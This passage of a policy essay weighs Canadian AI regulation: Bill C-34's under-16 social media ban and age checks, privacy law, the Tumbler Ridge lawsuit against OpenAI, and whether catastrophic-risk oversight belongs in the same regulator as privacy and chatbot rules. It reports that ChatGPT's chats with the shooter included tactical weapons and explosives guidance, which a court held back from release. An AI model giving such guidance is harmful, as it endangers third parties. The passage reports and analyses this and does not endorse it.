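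Age checks set privacy against child protection, a conflict in which people focused on catastrophic risk have little at stake. Bill C-34 would bar children under 16 from holding accounts on certain social media services, which requires finding out who is under 16. LeBrun (2026) reports in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* that advocacy groups believe the checks would risk "significant harms" to vulnerable communities. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked members of parliament to rethink them (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

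Secrecy is another problem, because the public can't judge a company's safeguards without evidence, and some of that evidence is dangerous. Survivors of the shooting and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. The company asked the court to keep the shooter's chats sealed, partly on privacy grounds. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on 8 December, The Canadian Press reports. She noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. But at the plaintiffs' request, she held back the passages with "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. The public will therefore be able to see how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, a disturbed young woman, without seeing that guidance.

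That solution suits chat logs better than tests of frontier models. In a report on whether a model can help make a pathogen, the dangerous details may be most of the evidence. An independent auditor with full access could read them and publish a conclusion, but outsiders would have to trust the auditor.

Companies can also invoke privacy selectively. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law in the Californian court while asking a court in British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner, who wanted documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

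### One statute or two?

The Tumbler Ridge case is a good argument for a single law. It involved a young person's mental health, advice on weapons, privacy and a threat to strangers, and a regulator responsible for only one of these could have left the rest to others. Safeguards also interfere with one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that it is harder to train a model to be both private and robust against attack than to achieve either alone, so separate regulators could set requirements that are reasonable individually but very difficult to meet together. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against attack, which suggests that few researchers are working on such conflicts.

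Canada is moving towards combined oversight of online safety and privacy, though not of catastrophic risk. *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (Global News) describes plans for one powerful regulator to oversee both, and Geist (2026) says in *The Missing Charter Statement* that a separate privacy bill, C-36, works in partnership with C-34. Canada's privacy commissioner had already found that OpenAI's collection of data to train ChatGPT was too broad (*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*). A combined regulator would have to weigh that kind of complaint against the wish for more reports to the police. It would spare companies contradictory orders, but it could also settle in private a conflict that two regulators would have to argue in public.

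Catastrophic risk fits badly into an agency that also handles privacy and chatbots. Privacy and chatbot rules apply to thousands of companies and work best when enforced publicly, while rules on severe risks apply to only a few developers. A regulator of severe risks needs weapons experts, classified information and the power to act within hours. A combined agency would also have one budget, and its director might spend it on whichever danger was in the news. Britain's AI institute began by working on both kinds of risk, then stopped working on bias when ministers changed its priorities. The EU covers both in one statute, but had to write largely separate duties for them.

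A broad bill also has a political drawback, because disputes over one part can delay the rest. Owen and Hayes's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged the Canadian government to add chatbots to an online harms law immediately, citing both Tumbler Ridge and Grok's fake nudes. This looked like the quick route because a bill was already in preparation. But two earlier attempts at such a law had failed, and in early December the new bill was still in committee. Geist's testimony there, as he describes it in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), dealt mainly with the ban for under-16s, the many matters left to later regulations, and censorship. The duty to interrupt conversations about killing people has to wait while parliament debates the social media ban.

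The delay is some evidence that a broad "safety" label can hold back popular measures by tying them to disputed ones, but not that the two camps must be rivals. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), even though nothing in the government's summary of the bill deals with pathogens or escaped AI agents.

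On balance, separate duties and regulators seem better, provided that the two systems share the rules and services that don't depend on the type of harm. One whistleblower law could protect an employee whether she is worried about a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers or about a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. The same independence rules could apply to every auditor. One office could receive all incident reports and pass each to the right regulator, so that a company could report a danger before deciding which kind it was.

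Legislators would also have to say who decides when the regulators disagree. If the privacy regulator wants a company to delete flagged chats after 30 days and the security regulator wants them kept for three years, the company should not be able to choose the cheaper rule. A court could decide, or the law could set the period. At Tumbler Ridge, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so under a 30-day limit the company would have deleted the chats that led to the ban months before the shooting.
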